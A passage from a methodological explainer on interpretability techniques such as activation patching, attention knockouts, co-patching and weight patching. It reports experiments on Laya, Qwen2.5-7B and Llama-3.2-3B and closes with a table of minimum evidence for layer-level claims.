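| Markers | Departments, topics | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Markers | Failures, sentiment | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Names | Departments, topics | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Names | Failures, sentiment | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

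Recovery at the markers rises most in layer 16 on both sets of questions (by 0.49 and 0.56), and recovery at the names falls in the same layer. Restoring the description, question or text tokens never changed recovery by more than 0.05. Laya's tokens can attend in both directions, so unlike in Llama or GPT-2, an increase at the markers is not exactly the effect of one layer's reading.

The knockouts don't depend on that assumption. On questions about failures and sentiment, the model followed the misplaced name 75.0% of the time. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14–17 cut that rate to 19.4%. Blocking the same attention in layers 12–15 left it at 65.0%, and in layers 18–21 at 57.5%. Across all layer windows and both sets of questions, blocking the markers' attention to the question, the other options or the text changed the rate by at most 5.9 percentage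 points.

When the researchers blocked one layer at a time, the rate fell by at least five points only for layers 13, 16, 17 and 20. Layers 13 and 16 also have the largest increments at the markers in the first row of the table. Two such different interventions are unlikely to agree this closely by accident.

A less specific intervention would have led to a different layer. When Khan and colleagues replaced the output of all the heads in one layer with an average, the largest drop in name-following came in layer 12. One likely reason is that layer 16 contains some strong heads that favour the name and others that work against it, so the effects of removing them all partly cancel out. Attention weights were also a poor guide to individual heads, since how much a head attended to the name had almost no correlation (0.01) with the effect of removing it.

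Another version of Laya shows how a knockout can miss a connection that still works. This version, trained with shuffled names, followed the misplaced name in only 11.2% of cases. Blocking its access to the names lowered this to 4.7%, which makes the connection look almost unused. But blocking attention to the *descriptions* in layers 14–17 raised the rate to 55.9%. The model still read the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them.

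The evidence strongly supports the claim that attention in layers 14 to 19 brings the name to the marker, but it does not establish where the model weighs the name against the description. The evidence also comes only from synthetic test questions and versions of Laya.

### How Qwen compares numbers

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. One clean prompt contained 99 and 61, and the corrupted prompt contained 12 and 61. A successful patch makes the model answer 12, because the patch transfers the information that the *first* number is larger and the model then reads that number from the corrupted prompt.

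The researchers patched the vector at the second number's last token. Patching it after layer 13 never worked, but patching it after layer 14 worked in 82.5% of 400 pairs. The second number was the same in both prompts, so the difference that made the patch work must have come from the first number, and most of it became available at this position in layer 14.

They then looked for the component responsible. Patching one direction in the output of head 14 alone gave the desired answer in 46% of cases. Patching the same direction in the residual stream just before the layer's MLP gave it in 71%, which suggests that other heads also write along this direction. The researchers had trained the direction on 128 separate pairs because an earlier one, trained on 16 pairs, had reached 100% on those pairs but only 69% on new ones.

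When the task involved three numbers, testing heads alone was not enough, since a single head's output has almost no effect in a corrupted residual stream. The researchers therefore restored the state after layer 13 at the same position together with each head's output in layer 14. This joint restoration is called a co-patch. Restoring the earlier state alone served as the baseline:

contribution of the head = recovery(earlier state + head) − recovery(earlier state)

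Without this baseline, a head that adds nothing could appear to restore what the layer-13 state had already restored. The subtraction measures only what the head adds when the earlier state is already clean.

The researchers patched the last token's whole vector after each of layers 18 to 22 to find where information about which of the three numbers is largest reaches that token. Recovery rose from 0.09 to 0.55 at layer 20, the largest step in this range. Recovery from patching the last token is certain to rise somewhere, so the finding is that so much of the rise happens in one layer. The step measures the effect of layer 20 attending to clean instead of corrupted earlier tokens.

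They then patched each head in layer 20 individually, without a co-patch, using the layer's whole attention block as the reference. This led them to head 27, which attends from the last token to the position of the largest number. The size of the step can't be read as a percentage of the work done, because their recovery score can exceed 1 between the two ends.

Hindupur and colleagues say that most of their evidence shows sufficiency and not necessity. Blocking the last token's attention to the numbers in layer 20 alone, and then in neighbouring layers, would test whether the model needs layer 20 for this step. In the two-number task, they patched both numbers' directions while holding 12 selected neurons in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 at their corrupted values. This made the patch much less effective, which indicates that part of the comparison runs through those neurons. The evidence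 is therefore stronger for layer 14 than for layer 20, where the researchers leave the head's mechanism to future work.

### Which weights are the source?

Activation tests can identify a layer whose weights did not change when the model learned a new ability. Suppose we fine-tune only the MLP of layer 2 in the toy model, so that it now reverses the sign of the number at the source. With an input of 1, the original model scores 1 and the tuned model scores −1. Copying the tuned model's attention output at layer 4 into the original model changes its score to −1, although layer 4 has the same weights in both models. Copying the *weights* of layer 4 instead leaves the score at 1, while copying those of layer 2 changes it to −1.

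In weight patching, Sun and colleagues score each exchanged head or neuron by a form of recovery:

recovery = (score with tuned component − original score) / (tuned score − original score)

They tested both approaches on a task in which Llama-3.2-3B had to answer in capital letters. Removing a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest greatly reduced this ability, but restoring those heads alone brought back little of it. Restoring the shallow neurons that weight patching ranked highest brought back much more. This fits their conclusion that the heads mostly route the signal.

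On three graphics cards, testing every neuron with the exact method took about 25 hours for the 3B model and would take about 20 days for a 13B model at the reported rate. A gradient estimate takes less than half a minute, but its top 1,000 neurons matched only 80% of the exact method's top 1,000 in the smaller model and 49% in the larger one.

Weight patching requires two models with the same architecture, one of which has a stronger form of the ability. It finds only what training changed between them. If the ability also depends on a layer that fine-tuning left unchanged, that layer gets a score of 0. For heads, Sun and colleagues exchanged only the query and output weights, because several heads may share keys and values. They would therefore miss changes in the key and value weights.

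The effects of weight exchanges can also overlap. Khan and colleagues copied half of the layers at a time from the version of Laya trained with shuffled names into the ordinary fine-tuned version. Copying layers 0–13 produced 66% of the full reduction in name-following, and copying layers 14–27 produced 65%. In a second pair of models, the figures were 21% and 45%. The figures add up to 131% for the first pair and 66% for the second, rather than 100%, so they cannot be the shares of the change that each half stores.

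### Minimum evidence for each claim

Few studies need every check. What is indispensable depends on the claim:

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The information is present after layer L | A probe that works on new prompts and beats shuffled labels, or a patch that beats random changes of equal size |
| Later layers use it from this position | A single-position patch that changes the answer as predicted, and does so more than matched control donors |
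| Layer L moves it between two positions | A step at L in the single-position curves, and a knockout of that connection in or around L that does more than knockouts of other connections |
| A component in layer L computes the result | Patches that can exchange the inputs just before the component and the result just after it |
| The behaviour needs layer L | Damage from corrupting the layer's own outputs, compared with other layers at a similar depth |
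| The behaviour does not need layer L | No damage from that test, including when possible backup layers are corrupted too |
| Layer L's weights store what fine-tuning added | A weight patch that restores the ability, compared with equally large patches elsewhere |
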